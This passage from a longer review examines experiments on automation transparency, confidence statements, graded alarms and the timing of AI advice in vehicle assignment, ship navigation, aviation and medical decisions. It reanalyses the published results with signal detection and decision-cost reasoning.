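Participants in the Australian task had all the information they needed to find the right answer, even without an extra display. The map showed the scores and symbols, and a separate window listed the effects in words. In the 2024 experiment, people chose the right vehicle on about 83% of practice missions without the Recommender. A fuller display showed them the Recommender's reasoning but no new facts about the mission.

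In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) separated the value of the information from that of the recommendation. They assigned 142 people to no extra display or to one with medium or high transparency. Each person completed 60 missions with recommendations and 60 without. The recommendations were right 82.5% of the time.

With a bare recommendation and the map, people chose correctly on about 86% of missions, judging by the published averages and tests. That is only slightly better than the 82.5% they would have scored by accepting every recommendation. When a medium or high display was added, they chose correctly on 91%. Without recommendations, accuracy was 86% with the extra displays and about the same without them.

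The researchers had expected the opposite, that people would study the information harder and gain more from it without a recommendation to lean on. Participants did judge the accuracy of the information slightly better without recommendations (94% against 93%). The gain from extra information was significant with a recommendation but not without one. However, a direct comparison of the two gains found no significant difference (p = .28), so the results don't show that extra information helps only alongside a recommendation.

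Correct decisions were slowest with the medium display, taking 19.9 seconds across missions with and without recommendations, compared with 15.7 with the high display and 14.2 with no extra display. Workload was also higher with the medium display than with the high one. Gegoff and colleagues attribute the high display's advantage over the medium one to its simple graphics, and point out that workload has tended to be higher in experiments with long texts or complicated pictures. The medium display also makes the task harder because it gives a total that the person can check only by redoing the sum, while the high display shows the sum.

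In the first convoy experiment, a short reason cut the acceptance of bad advice by about two thirds, while the high display in the 2024 vehicle experiment hardly changed it. The tasks differ in too many ways for a strict comparison. Most notably, convoy operators had to remember their commander's messages, and a reason such as "dense fog" showed them which one mattered. Vehicle operators could already see every relevant fact, and they still had to work out which of the high display's bars, if any, was wrong.

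## Alerts that state how certain the system is

Vehicle operators with the high display could see how the Recommender had worked out each score, but not which missions deserved a second look. A confidence statement such as "80% confident" can help them pick out those missions by giving the chance that the advice is right. The dispatcher can check a reason such as "flood on the south road" on a camera, but she can judge a confidence figure only by the program's record. The program is well calibrated if about 80 of every 100 recommendations marked "80%" prove correct.

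Chen and colleagues include the chance of success in level 3 of their transparency model, but Tatasciore and colleagues treat confidence as separate from transparency because a probability doesn't show how the system works. If an alert gives only the time of a flood report, the reader has to judge whether the flooding has ended, whereas a well-calibrated "60% confident" already accounts for how long floods last.

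### When a confidence statement can change a decision

Let A be the cost of an incorrect acceptance, R the cost of an incorrect rejection and P the chance that the advice is right. Accepting costs (1 − P) × A on average, and rejecting costs P × R. Accepting is therefore the better choice when

P > A / (A + R)

Suppose the program marks half of its messages "90% confident" and half "60% confident", and both figures are accurate, so 75% of its advice is right overall. On Monday, a needless trip by the north road wastes 10 minutes, while meeting a flood on the south road wastes 60. The dispatcher should accept any advice that is more than 14% likely to be right. On Tuesday, roadworks increase the time wasted by a needless trip to 40 minutes, and drivers have found a way round the flood that adds only 20. She should now accept only advice that is more than 67% likely to be right.

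| | No statement | "90% confident" | "60% confident" | Average loss with statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Accept: lose 2.5 min | Accept: lose 1 min | Accept: lose 4 min | 2.5 min |
| Tuesday | Accept: lose 10 min | Accept: lose 4 min | Reject: lose 12 min | 8 min |

The system's statements of certainty are equally accurate on both days, but they are useless on Monday because she should accept everything regardless of the stated certainty. On Tuesday they save two minutes per message, because a stated certainty of 60% changes her choice.

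Confidence statements can also change whether she checks, which can make them worth having even if they make her decisions less accurate. Suppose a call to a driver on the south road takes six minutes and always gives her the right answer. On Tuesday, without confidence statements, she should call every time. With them, she should call only when a message states 60% confidence and accept the other messages. This reduces her average loss from six minutes to five, although she goes from making no mistakes to being wrong on 5% of messages.

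### Confidence in the vehicle experiment

In the 2024 vehicle-assignment experiment, 67 participants saw the words "somewhat confident" or "highly confident" beside each recommendation, and the other 64 saw no confidence statement. Everyone completed 100 missions with the low display and 100 with the high one. In training, participants learned that "somewhat" meant 60% and "highly" meant 90%.

The statements were perfectly calibrated. In each set of 100 missions, the Recommender was somewhat confident on 50 and got 30 of those right, and it was highly confident on the other 50 and got 45 right. The table gives the averages that Tatasciore and colleagues report across both displays.

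| | Correct acceptance | Correct rejection | d′ | c | Time for a correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No confidence statement | 88% | 73% | 1.99 | −0.31 | 11.3 s |
| With statements, all missions | 89% | 72% | 1.98 | −0.33 | 11.1 s |
| "Somewhat confident" only | 87% | 74% | 1.87 | −0.23 | 12.0 s |
| "Highly confident" only | 91% | 64% | 1.80 | −0.53 | 10.3 s |

None of the differences between the first two rows is significant. Participants did read the statements, though. When the Recommender's stated confidence was high, they accepted more of its good advice and more of its bad advice, and they decided faster. All of these differences are significant, but the difference in d′ is not, so people moved their threshold for accepting advice from one mission to the next without getting better at telling good advice from bad. Each label appeared in half of the missions, so the shifts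 roughly cancelled out in the averages.

The shift was in the right direction, and signal detection theory gives an idea of how large it should have been. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, the criterion that produces the fewest errors is

c = −ln[P / (1 − P)] / d′

where ln is the natural logarithm. With a d′ of 1.8, roughly what the group's acceptance rates imply, the best values are −0.23 at 60% confidence and −1.22 at 90%. Participants' average at 60% was exactly −0.23. At 90% it was only −0.53, so they were still too reluctant to accept.

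That reluctance made participants less accurate. They considered each "highly confident" recommendation and were wrong on nearly six missions in 50, whereas someone who accepted every one without looking at the map would have been wrong on five. Participants lost more by rejecting good advice than they gained by catching bad advice, even though their 64% rate of correct rejections, taken alone, looks like overreliance.

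Even ideal use of the statements would have reduced errors only slightly. For a person with a d′ of 1.8, the best possible error rate is about 14.6% without them and 12.8% with them. The published averages imply actual rates of about 16% and 15%. A gain of less than two missions in 100 would be hard to detect between groups of 64 and 67 people who varied as much as these did, so the experiment is good evidence only against a large benefit.

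Low confidence apparently did not lead people to use the high display when it mattered most, although Tatasciore and colleagues had hoped it would. On "somewhat confident" missions, people rejected 75% of the bad advice with the high display and 74% with the low one. The high display also did not improve discrimination more when confidence was low than when it was high.

People took 1.7 seconds longer to make correct decisions when the Recommender was less confident, possibly because they checked its advice more. However, about 36% of those correct decisions were rejections of its advice, compared with 7% when it was highly confident. If rejecting advice takes longer than accepting it, this difference explains some of the delay.

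The researchers assigned the labels at random within the right and wrong recommendations, so "somewhat confident" missions were no harder than the others. A real system would probably be less confident in cases that also look difficult to the person, who might already be suspicious, so its statements could add less than they did here.

Other experiments have also found little benefit from showing a system's confidence. *Preventing Misuse and Disuse of Automated Systems* (Price, 2012) compared several ways of showing confidence in advice on prescription drug plans, including facial expressions. None improved trust or performance compared with leaving confidence out. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) found no benefit from confidence estimates beside the advice in a ship-navigation task.

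### Graded alarms

Alarms that report several levels of likelihood have performed better. Designers often set an ordinary binary (on/off) alarm to trigger at weak signs of trouble so that it misses little, but it then raises many false alarms and people begin to ignore it. A graded alarm separates the weak signs from the strong ones.

Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested this idea in 1988, using what they called "likelihood alarm displays". Participants' main task was tracking, but they also watched four numbers for a signal. Alerts from a simulated monitoring system indicated how likely a signal was. The researchers concluded that these displays can help people divide their attention between tasks without necessarily adding to the load. The study had only four participants, and the benefit over binary alarms appeared only when workload was high.

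Wiczorek and Manzey (2014), in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, ran a larger comparison with 60 people in a simulated chemical plant. Participants ordered chemicals while an alarm system inspected 100 containers for faults. It raised 68 alerts, of which about 43% were true. For half of the participants, all the alerts were identical alarms. The other half saw 16 alarms that were 88% likely to be true and 52 warnings that were 29% likely to be true. Some people in each half could also open a picture that showed for certain whether a container was faulty.

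When people could not check the picture, they repaired the container after about 70% of the binary alarms. With graded alerts, they did so after 99% of the alarms and 31% of the warnings, and they made fewer wrong decisions. When people could check the picture, the two systems led to equally few wrong decisions, but people checked less often with graded alerts. They checked 92% of the warnings and only 37% of the alarms, while users of the binary system checked 92% of its alarms. Users of the graded system also completed more orders correctly, whether or not they could check. As with the dispatcher's phone calls, part of the benefit was saved time rather than better accuracy.

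Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk (2014), in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, tested whether more alert levels would help further. Their 44 participants had no picture to check, and after practice the researchers told them how often each kind of alert was right. One group had binary alarms, and a second had the same alarms and warnings as before. For a third group, the system split the 52 warnings into 18 amber ones, which were right half the time, and 34 yellow ones, which were right 18% of the time.

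With the binary system, which had only one kind of alert, people responded to 38 of the 68 alarms. With two kinds of alert, they responded to all 16 alarms and 12 of the 52 warnings. With three kinds, they responded to all 16 alarms, 12 of the 18 amber warnings and one of the 34 yellow ones. Each added kind of alert significantly reduced wrong decisions. The graded systems led to fewer unnecessary repairs than the binary one, but they did not significantly reduce missed faults.

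These response counts show where the improvement came from. Participants had only the alert to go on, so their choices among alerts of the same kind were effectively random. Either kind of mistake lost them two points. The table compares the number of errors this implies with the fewest anyone could expect to make.

| | Best possible errors on 68 alerts | Errors implied by people's responses |
|---|---|---|
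| One kind of alert | 29 | 35 |
| Two kinds | 17 | 22 |
| Three kinds | 17 | 18 |

With binary alarms that are right 43% of the time, the best policy under this scoring is to ignore them all. Separating out the 16 strong alarms makes it best to act on those, which lowers the minimum number of errors from 29 to 17. Splitting the remaining warnings into amber and yellow does not lower the minimum further, because an amber warning is as likely to be right as wrong, but it still helped the participants. When the warnings were not split and were right 29% of the time, participants repaired about a quarter of the containers, although they should have repaired none. When the warnings were split, they ignored nearly all of the yellow ones.

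Wiczorek and colleagues suspected that people were treating red and amber as "yes" and yellow as "no". If so, a binary alarm with a stricter threshold should work just as well. It would go off 34 times, and someone who responded every time would make 17 errors on the same 68 containers. The Berlin laboratory later tested such an alarm. People acted on almost every alarm, and they missed fewer faults than users of either graded system, even though the alarm stayed silent for more of them.

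A stricter binary alarm is a good solution only if missed faults cost little enough. If a missed fault costs three times as much as an unnecessary repair, people should repair whenever the chance of a fault exceeds 25%. They should then respond to the single group of warnings, where the chance is 29%, and to every binary alarm. In that case, two kinds of alert are no better than one, but splitting off the yellow warnings is useful. If a missed fault costs ten times as much, people should respond to every alert. The stricter alarm would then be the worst choice, because it would not alert its users to the six faults behind the yellow warnings.

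Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that graded alarms worked better than the confidence statements they tested because people using the alarms had a second task and less time to verify each alert. Participants in the Berlin experiments also had less information. Without the picture, a chemical-plant operator had only the alert to judge a container by, while a vehicle operator could work out the answer from the map.

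### Confidence that changes during a flight

In both of these tasks, the system gave its confidence once and the person made one decision. A pilot who responds to ice on an aircraft can try another response if the first does not work. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, studied this situation with 30 instructor pilots, who each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. A neural network helped them detect and handle icing. Half of the pilots knew only the network's overall reliability, and the other half also saw continually updated information about its confidence.

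Pilots who saw updated confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice than those who saw a fixed average. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. The fixed average could not have prompted such a reversal, because it stayed the same regardless of how the flight was going. But the experiment can't show how much of the benefit came from the updates during an approach and how much from knowing from the start on which approaches to doubt the aid.

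The confidence levels in this experiment also differed far more in accuracy than those in the vehicle task. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, the icing aid was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high and 25% of the time when it was low. A pilot who has no other evidence and considers both mistakes equally bad should therefore accept high-confidence advice and reject low-confidence advice. The Recommender's "somewhat confident" advice was still right 60% of the time, so someone in the same position should have accepted it.

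Some pilots reported that they always rejected low-confidence advice. A quarter of that advice was correct, so this rule would be right three times in four. To recognise when the advice is correct, a pilot would need evidence about the ice itself, such as the aid's reasons or the way the aircraft was handling.

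## Ship-collision experiments and the pooled evidence on explanations

The vehicle operators and pilots received extra information with each recommendation. Designers can instead explain beforehand how a system reaches its advice and keep the alerts short. Pharmer and colleagues ran two experiments on avoiding collisions at sea. One gave participants an explanation before the task, and the other added a confidence figure to every alert.

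### The task

Participants steered a ship on a screen while another approached. They had learned that a ship must give way to another on its right and should pass behind it, usually by turning right. Sixteen seconds into each trial, a decision aid called Caskade recommended turning left, turning right or staying on course. Participants then had eight seconds to pause the simulation and choose a manoeuvre, which they could not change later. Their score combined the distance between the ships, the size of the detour and whether they had followed the rules.

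Caskade gave each turn a penalty from 0 to 1 on each of the same three factors and recommended the turn with the lower total. Suppose a right turn passes close to the other ship (0.8), requires a moderate detour (0.5) and follows the rules (0), for a total of 1.3. A left turn leaves plenty of room (0.1), requires a small detour (0.1) and breaks the rules (1), for a total of 1.2, so Caskade recommends it. Participants knew the three factors but not how Caskade combined them.

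### An explanation before the task

In the first experiment, 72 psychology students each completed 40 scenarios, 32 of which required a turn. Caskade recommended the wrong turn in four of the 32, so its turn advice was 87.5% reliable. The students knew that the advice was imperfect but not how often it was wrong.

Participants accepted 72% of the correct turn advice and 68% of the incorrect advice, so they could hardly tell the two apart (d′ was about 0.1). They accepted 82% of the correct advice to turn right but 61% of the correct advice to turn left, against the rule they had learned.

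Every participant received the explanation, so Pharmer and colleagues compare these results with a 2020 study by Wickens and others, in which Caskade did not account for the rules. They report that acceptance of advice to turn left rose from 48% to 61%, and acceptance of all turn advice from 66% to 72%. But their introduction gives the 2020 figures as 63% and 71%, which would leave almost no improvement. The two sets of figures may be based on different trials.

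Even if the increase is real, the explanation may not have caused it. The researchers had also changed Caskade's calculation and how they scored participants. The new calculation counted a broken rule against a left turn, so Caskade should have recommended left turns only when the case for them was stronger. Students might have accepted more of that advice even without an explanation.

Acceptance of incorrect advice fell from 85% to 68%. This is more encouraging, because people who had just become more willing to follow Caskade would have accepted more incorrect advice. But each student saw only four incorrect recommendations, and the new calculation may have made different mistakes from the old one. The evidence on safety is also unclear, because Pharmer and colleagues first say that safety improved over the 2020 study, but say in their general discussion that the ships passed at equivalent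 distances.

The researchers wanted the acceptance rate to come closer to Caskade's reliability, and they describe the higher rate as better calibrated. Matching the two rates is a poor target for people who can't tell good advice from bad. Someone who matches Caskade's reliability by accepting 87.5% of its advice at random will be wrong on about 22% of turns, while someone who accepts all of it will be wrong on 12.5%. The students were wrong on about a third of turns.

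### A confidence figure with every alert

The second experiment had 56 students and first appeared, in shorter form, in *When Transparency Fails* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2022). All the students received the explanation beforehand, and half also saw Caskade's confidence beside each recommendation. The researchers lowered the turn advice's reliability to 75% and put the mistakes on the harder problems, where left and right turns differed less in safety.

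| Difficulty | Turns | Stated confidence | Advice that was correct | Advice accepted, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9 | 75–80% | 100% | 81% |
| Medium | 11 | 70–74% | 73% | 73% |
| Hard | 12 | 65–69% | 58% | 64% |

Pharmer and colleagues expected students to rely on the aid more on hard problems, but the students relied on it less. The researchers suggest that students learned from their scores that Caskade often failed on such problems, and perhaps also overrated their own judgement.

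The confidence figure had no significant effect on acceptance, safety or trust. The table gives the average acceptance rates for turn advice in both experiments. The last two columns, calculated from those averages, compare the students' errors with those of someone who accepts all the advice.

| | Correct advice accepted | Incorrect advice accepted | Errors in 32 turns | Errors if accepting everything |
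|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: explanation | 72% | 68% | 10.6 | 4 |
| Second experiment: explanation only | 75% | 51% | 10.2 | 8 |
| Second experiment: explanation and confidence | 76% | 61% | 10.6 | 8 |

When the advice was correct, the confidence figure probably made little difference. The evidence for this is fairly good, since the data are about three times as likely if the figure had no effect. Its effect on how people handled incorrect advice is much less certain. People who saw the figure accepted nine percentage points more of the incorrect advice, with a 95% interval from about −8 to 26 points, so the figure could have done real harm.

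The stated confidence also had little chance of helping. It never fell below 65%, so if accepting wrong advice and rejecting correct advice are equally bad, a person with no other evidence never had a reason to reject the advice. It was also too low on easy problems, where it was 75–80% although the advice was always correct. Students rejected about a fifth of that advice.

Rejecting the incorrect advice may not have been safer. According to the published table, students who followed it passed 56 to 58 pixels from the other ship, while those who rejected it passed only 21 pixels away. Caskade's advice counted as wrong if it scored worse on safety, detour and rules combined, so a wrong turn could occasionally be safer. But such a large gap is hard to explain. The table may contain a mistake, because its acceptance rates for incorrect advice (46% for left turns and 54% for right turns) can't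 average to the 56.6% given in the text.

### Learning once or reading every time

These experiments don't show whether an explanation beforehand works better than a reason with every alert, because everyone received the explanation and a confidence figure gives no reason for the advice. A proper test would use one version of Caskade and compare four groups given the explanation, a reason with each alert, both, or neither.

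The two methods take different amounts of time. If the dispatcher handles 100 recommendations a day and needs three seconds to read each reason, she spends five minutes a day on reasons. A single explanation takes ten minutes once, plus a refresher if she forgets it. A three-second delay may not matter in a quiet office, but it could on a ship with eight seconds left to turn.

Evidence from vehicle assignment suggests that people can't always spare the attention that fuller displays require. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure on automation use?*, participants had either 25 or 12 seconds to decide. Fuller displays improved accuracy but did not offset the harm from the shorter deadline. In *The benefits of automation transparency* (2025), only people with better control of their attention became more accurate with a fuller display. If people get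 an explanation beforehand, they don't have to read it under pressure, but they still have to remember it at the right moment.

An alert that gives a reason, such as "flood on the south road", can point the dispatcher to the particular mistake. If she learned in training that the program is slow to delete old flood reports, she knows about a common weakness but not which of today's 100 recommendations it affects. She could become suspicious of all of them, including the many that have nothing to do with floods.

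General knowledge of how a system works is more useful when the operator learns of a fault from another source. Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, describes an example from Lyons, who proposed an early model of robot transparency. A robot finds emergency zones by combining satellite images with data from ground sensors. An operator who knows this and hears that someone has tampered with the sensors can doubt the robot's findings, even if its messages never mention sensors.

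Neither method reveals every mistake. In *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use*, Short (2026) asked 208 people in one experiment and 163 in another to decide whether to close a school because of forecast snow. Some saw the raw data behind the forecast. In one experiment, the forecasts failed because weather is hard to predict, so the data agreed even with wrong forecasts. In the other, the program had miscalculated, so the data could reveal the mistake by contradicting the forecast. The raw data tended to help more when forecasts were 70% reliable than 90% reliable, but Short describes this only as a trend.

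The two methods may also affect blanket compliance differently. An explanation beforehand can make a whole class of advice more acceptable, such as left turns that break a rule, whether or not a given turn is wise. A reason with each alert at least lets people accept one left turn and reject the next, though they may still accept both because each comes with a reason.

### What the reviews found

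Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023), in *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency*, pooled studies of many kinds of automation. Rajabiyazdi (2023), in *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*, puts the number at 81. Short gives these effect sizes from their analysis:

| Effect of adding or increasing transparency | Overall | Routine operation | When automation fails |
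|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | −0.99 | −1.02 | −0.44 |
| Dependence on automation | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.92 |
| Trust | 0.81 | 0.72 | 1.12 |

Effect sizes like these usually express a difference in standard deviations. If these do, an effect of −0.99 means that about 84% of people with the more transparent system make fewer errors than the average person with the less transparent one. For −0.44, the share is about 67%. Pharmer and colleagues also say that transparency had a medium benefit for speed. They call its benefit for accuracy large in their introduction, which fits Short's figure, but "small to medium" in their discussion.

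The fall in errors when automation fails is the most useful of these results, because errors should rise in those cases if transparency only makes people more willing to follow the system. But dependence also rose most when automation failed, which is hard to reconcile with fewer errors if dependence means following bad advice. The two figures may come from different studies, or "failure" may include breakdowns that people can easily notice.

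The trust figures are less informative about decisions. In the ship experiments, differences in trust accounted for between a fifth and just under half of the variation in how often people followed Caskade.

The systematic review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* is more cautious. Van de Merwe and colleagues screened 1,575 articles and kept 17, with samples of 10 to 176 people. They did not calculate an average effect, because some of the articles reported too few statistics. They sorted the studies by what people had to do:

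| Task | Studies | Decisions and performance | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respond to proposals | 6 | Mostly better | No change |
| Supervise and step in | 5 | Mostly better | Mostly lower |
| Monitor only | 6 | Rarely measured | Mixed |

When people responded to proposals, transparency slowed them in one study, sped them up in two and made no difference in another. Only two of the 17 studies found higher workload. In one, the increase was mainly in physical demand, as in the first convoy experiment, and its researchers thought participants might have counted the extra reading as physical effort.

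Even within a category, the effect of transparency can depend on the task. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, by Skraaning and Jamieson, reports three experiments with nuclear plant operators. Transparency helped when the automation controlled individual components, but not when an agent ran whole procedures and operators followed its activity on separate displays. Van de Merwe and colleagues note that the operators following the agent became worse at detecting problems in the plant, perhaps because the extra displays drew their attention away from it.

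Rajabiyazdi reached the least favourable conclusion, which was that the ten studies in her pooled analysis of performance don't show that transparency improves it on average. She had found 46 eligible experiments, 30 of which measured task performance. The pooled analysis tested the effect of adding one type of information about the automation to what people already saw. Ten varied studies may be too few to detect a benefit, so the result doesn't show that transparency has no effect. She had also not yet assessed the quality of the studies or the risk that researchers had left disappointing results unpublished.

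### What an average can hide

Sargent and colleagues and Rajabiyazdi disagree partly because they compared different things. Sargent and colleagues counted raw data, confidence ratings and instructions about an algorithm as transparency. An analysis that includes comparisons between no information and several kinds at once can find a larger effect than one limited to adding a single item. The dispatcher's employer could not use either average to decide whether an alert should include the age of a flood report.

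Meta-analysts can allow for real differences between studies with a random-effects model. It estimates the average effect, m, and the spread of the true effects around it, τ. A designer needs to know where the effect of the next display is likely to fall, which is the prediction interval:

m ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

SE is the standard error of the average, and t is a multiplier of about 2.3 for a 95% interval with ten studies. If m is 0.4, SE is 0.2 and τ is 0.5, the average effect is just statistically significant, but the prediction interval runs from about −0.8 to 1.6. More than one in five new displays would make performance worse, a risk that the average alone doesn't show.

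Another problem arises when studies report only overall errors, which can fall simply because people accept more of everything. If H and F, the acceptance rates for correct and incorrect advice, both rise by Δ, the overall error changes by

−pΔ + (1 − p)Δ = −(2p − 1)Δ

where p is the system's reliability. If people accept ten percentage points more of everything, their error rate falls by 7.5 points when the system is 87.5% reliable and by 5 points when it is 75% reliable. At 50% it doesn't change. Most experiments use fairly reliable systems, so a meta-analysis of overall errors can find a clear benefit even if people are accepting more bad advice.

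Reviews can lose the distinction between using correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice, even when the original researchers kept it. Van de Merwe and colleagues write that three studies found improvements in both, but their more detailed account mentions separate gains in only one. It describes the other two as showing more correct responses or better overall accuracy. One of those two involved a "Recommender" for uninhabited vehicles. It appears to be the 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and others that Tatasciore and colleagues cite as evidence that transparency made people reject bad advice less often. Both accounts could be accurate if people accepted enough additional good advice to outweigh the extra mistakes, or if the reviewers were comparing different displays.

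The reviews' conclusions also depend on which studies they include. Van de Merwe and colleagues found no study in which transparency reduced decision accuracy, but none of the tasks they describe matches the convoy experiments. Bhaskara's earlier review of five studies included reports of those experiments and concluded that some information about an agent's reasoning helps, but too much can worsen performance.

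A more informative meta-analysis would collect H, F and reliability from each experiment and compare only similar additions to an alert. Tatasciore and colleagues came closest to this by pooling six vehicle experiments from their own laboratory.

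## Medical decisions: what the advice contains and whether it comes first

In the vehicle and ship experiments, people usually received a recommendation, and the researchers varied what came with it. A medical system can also organise the facts without making a recommendation, or withhold its recommendation until the doctor has formed a view. Doctors already know the work, while many participants in the experiments discussed so far were students learning a task.

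### A summary, with or without a recommendation

*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested AI support for emergency decisions about injured children. Thirty-five clinicians from six US health systems each worked through 12 cases based on real patients. For each case, the clinician listened to a spoken report of about 90 seconds, then had 30 more seconds to finish deciding whether the child needed a blood transfusion and whether they needed neurosurgery.

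Three cases came with no support. In three others, a display listed the findings as the voice reported them and highlighted the abnormal ones. The remaining six had the same display, and a risk estimate and a recommendation about each treatment also appeared when the report ended. The researchers simulated the system so that nine of the 12 recommendations each participant saw were right. Participants knew that the system could make mistakes, but not how often.

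One clinician had technical problems, which left 816 decisions by 34 people. The table compares the odds of a correct decision (correct decisions for each incorrect one) with the odds without support. It also separates final answers chosen during the report from those chosen afterwards.

| | Odds compared with no support | 95% interval | Correct, chosen during the report | Correct, chosen afterwards |
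|---|---|---|---|---|
| No support | 1 | – | 56% | 55% |
| Summary | 1.26 | 0.79 to 1.98 | 55% | 65% |
| Summary and recommendation | 1.80 | 1.21 to 2.70 | 64% | 68% |

Only the display with recommendations was significantly better than no support. But the two displays did not differ significantly from each other (p = .15), so these results don't show that the recommendations caused the improvement.

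The answers clinicians chose during the report are another reason for doubt. The two displays were identical up to that point, yet 64% of these answers were correct with one and 55% with the other. Part of the gap arises because the 64% excludes clinicians who corrected a wrong answer after seeing the recommendation, but including them lowers the figure only to about 62%. Chance, differences between the cases or the expectation of a recommendation could explain the rest.

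The recommendations often came too late to affect the decision. In 103 of the 306 decisions with a correct recommendation, the clinician had answered and moved on before it appeared. In another 51, the clinician had already chosen the wrong answer and kept it. Clinicians changed only 15 wrong answers to right ones. The paper also lists 15 changes to a wrong answer after a correct recommendation, but that figure may be an error because the counts for this group add up to three fewer than the stated total.

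The late arrival of recommendations also limited the harm from bad advice. Clinicians saw an incorrect recommendation in 71 decisions and gave the same wrong answer in 34 of them. In 26 of those 34, they had chosen that answer before the recommendation appeared, so automation bias does not explain the match. Only two people changed a correct answer to match the bad advice. Mastrianni and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between decisions with correct and incorrect recommendations, as we would expect if most people had already made up their minds.

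Someone who waited for every recommendation and followed it would have been right 75% of the time, more often than the clinicians were. Twelve of them said they had ignored the recommendations. Some thought the advice was too crude for decisions that depend on many factors, and others didn't trust a system whose training they knew nothing about. Even so, more participants preferred recommendations than preferred no support, and neither display slowed them down.

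Showing the recommendation earlier would give it more influence, but it would then rest on less information. Clinicians gave about half of their first answers after hearing the ambulance report and first vital signs, but before they heard the physical examination findings. Early collision warnings involve a similar trade-off, because the danger is less certain when there is more time to act.

### Advice before or after a first answer

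An AI system can finish reading an X-ray before the radiologist starts, so designers can choose when to show its findings. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) gave 19 veterinary radiologists 40 X-rays of dogs and asked which of 33 possible findings each image showed. An AI model flagged the findings it rated as likely. Eleven radiologists saw the flags from the start. The other eight recorded provisional answers first, then saw the flags and could revise their answers.

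The radiologists who saw the flags at once reported 71% of the flagged findings, compared with 65% for those who answered before seeing them. This difference is significant only at the study's lenient threshold of .1 (p = .07). The model flagged a finding if its confidence was at least 60%. Findings near this cut-off give clearer evidence, because those just above and just below it should look much alike to a radiologist.

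| | Findings reported, AI confidence 55–59% (no flag) | Findings reported, AI confidence 60–65% (flag) |
|---|---|---|
| Flags shown at once | 20% | 48% |
| First answer, then flags | 25% | 40% |

The flag seems to have strongly influenced people who saw it immediately, but it had less influence on those who had already committed to a decision.

When people had to give their own answer before seeing the advice, they agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. The next table covers the findings on which the lead radiologist expected experts to disagree least, so the right answers are most certain. d′ and c are calculated from the published averages.

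| | Agreed with correct AI | Agreed with incorrect AI | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags shown at once | 96% | 38% | 2.06 | −0.72 |
| First answer, then flags | 94% | 34% | 1.97 | −0.57 |

On these figures, radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often but were no better at telling when it was wrong. With so few people, both differences in agreement could be due to chance.

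If these rates are right, the better order depends on the system's reliability. This model was right about 94% of findings overall. At that level, the error rate would be about 6% if the flags were shown at once and 8% if they were shown only after a first answer. Asking for an answer before showing the flags would reduce errors only if the system were right less than two thirds of the time.

The radiologists who answered first hardly used the AI. They changed 70 of their 10,560 answers, and revised only about 5% of those the AI contradicted, so their final answers must be close to what they would have given without it. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that reopening a finished analysis takes effort, and in this task it meant going back through a list of 33 findings. Doctors might be more willing to reconsider a single diagnosis.

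The radiologists who answered first found the AI useful on 17% of images, compared with 36% for those who saw its flags at once, but this difference was not significant. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image. The order hardly affected findings that would need immediate treatment. Radiologists reported 67% of those flags when they saw them at once and 65% when they answered first. This comparison was not planned in advance, but it suggests that radiologists looked for the serious problems themselves, whatever the AI had flagged.

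### Slowing people down

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found a more selective effect in a non-clinical task. They analysed answers from 199 online participants, who looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI, which identified the right ingredient 75% of the time, suggested replacements and gave reasons.

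Some designs showed participants the advice immediately, and one of these added a confidence figure when the AI was unsure. Other designs made participants wait 30 seconds for the advice, click a button to get it, or give a first answer before seeing it. The researchers call these three designs "cognitive forcing functions" because they are meant to make people think before accepting the advice. Each participant used two of the designs tested.

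The table shows how well people picked out the ingredient to replace. The last row is calculated from the first two.

| | No AI | Advice at once | Delay, request or first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the AI was right | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |

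When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs more than tripled the share of correct answers, but people still did much worse than those who had no AI. The forcing designs raised accuracy by 19 points on the quarter of questions the AI got wrong but seem to have lowered it by about five points on the rest, so overall accuracy barely changed.

Unlike the radiologists, these participants became more selective about which advice they followed. When the advice was shown immediately, the share of correct answers when the AI was right was eight points higher than the share of wrong suggestions that people followed. With the forcing designs, the gap was 19 points. The AI's mistakes may have been easier to catch in this task. They came from failing to recognise the main source of carbohydrate on the plate, so anyone who had already studied the picture could notice that the rice, for example, was missing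 from the AI's list.

Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three forcing designs, so their results don't show that answering before seeing the advice is better than waiting 30 seconds for it.

Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the ones that gave advice immediately (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also trusted the forcing designs slightly less (3.72 against 3.91) and liked them slightly less (3.62 against 3.78), but those differences were not significant. People who trusted or liked their system more tended to do worse when it was wrong, so a hospital that chose the design its doctors preferred could pick the one that misleads them most.

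The benefit also depended on the person. On the full task, which included choosing the best replacement, people who enjoy demanding mental work answered correctly in 11% of the cases where the AI was wrong with the forcing designs, compared with 2% without them. For everyone else, the rise from 3% to 6% was not significant.

### When the adviser is good, or time is short

A yes-or-no answer either changes or stays the same, but a numerical estimate can move part of the way. Researchers measure this movement with the weight of advice:

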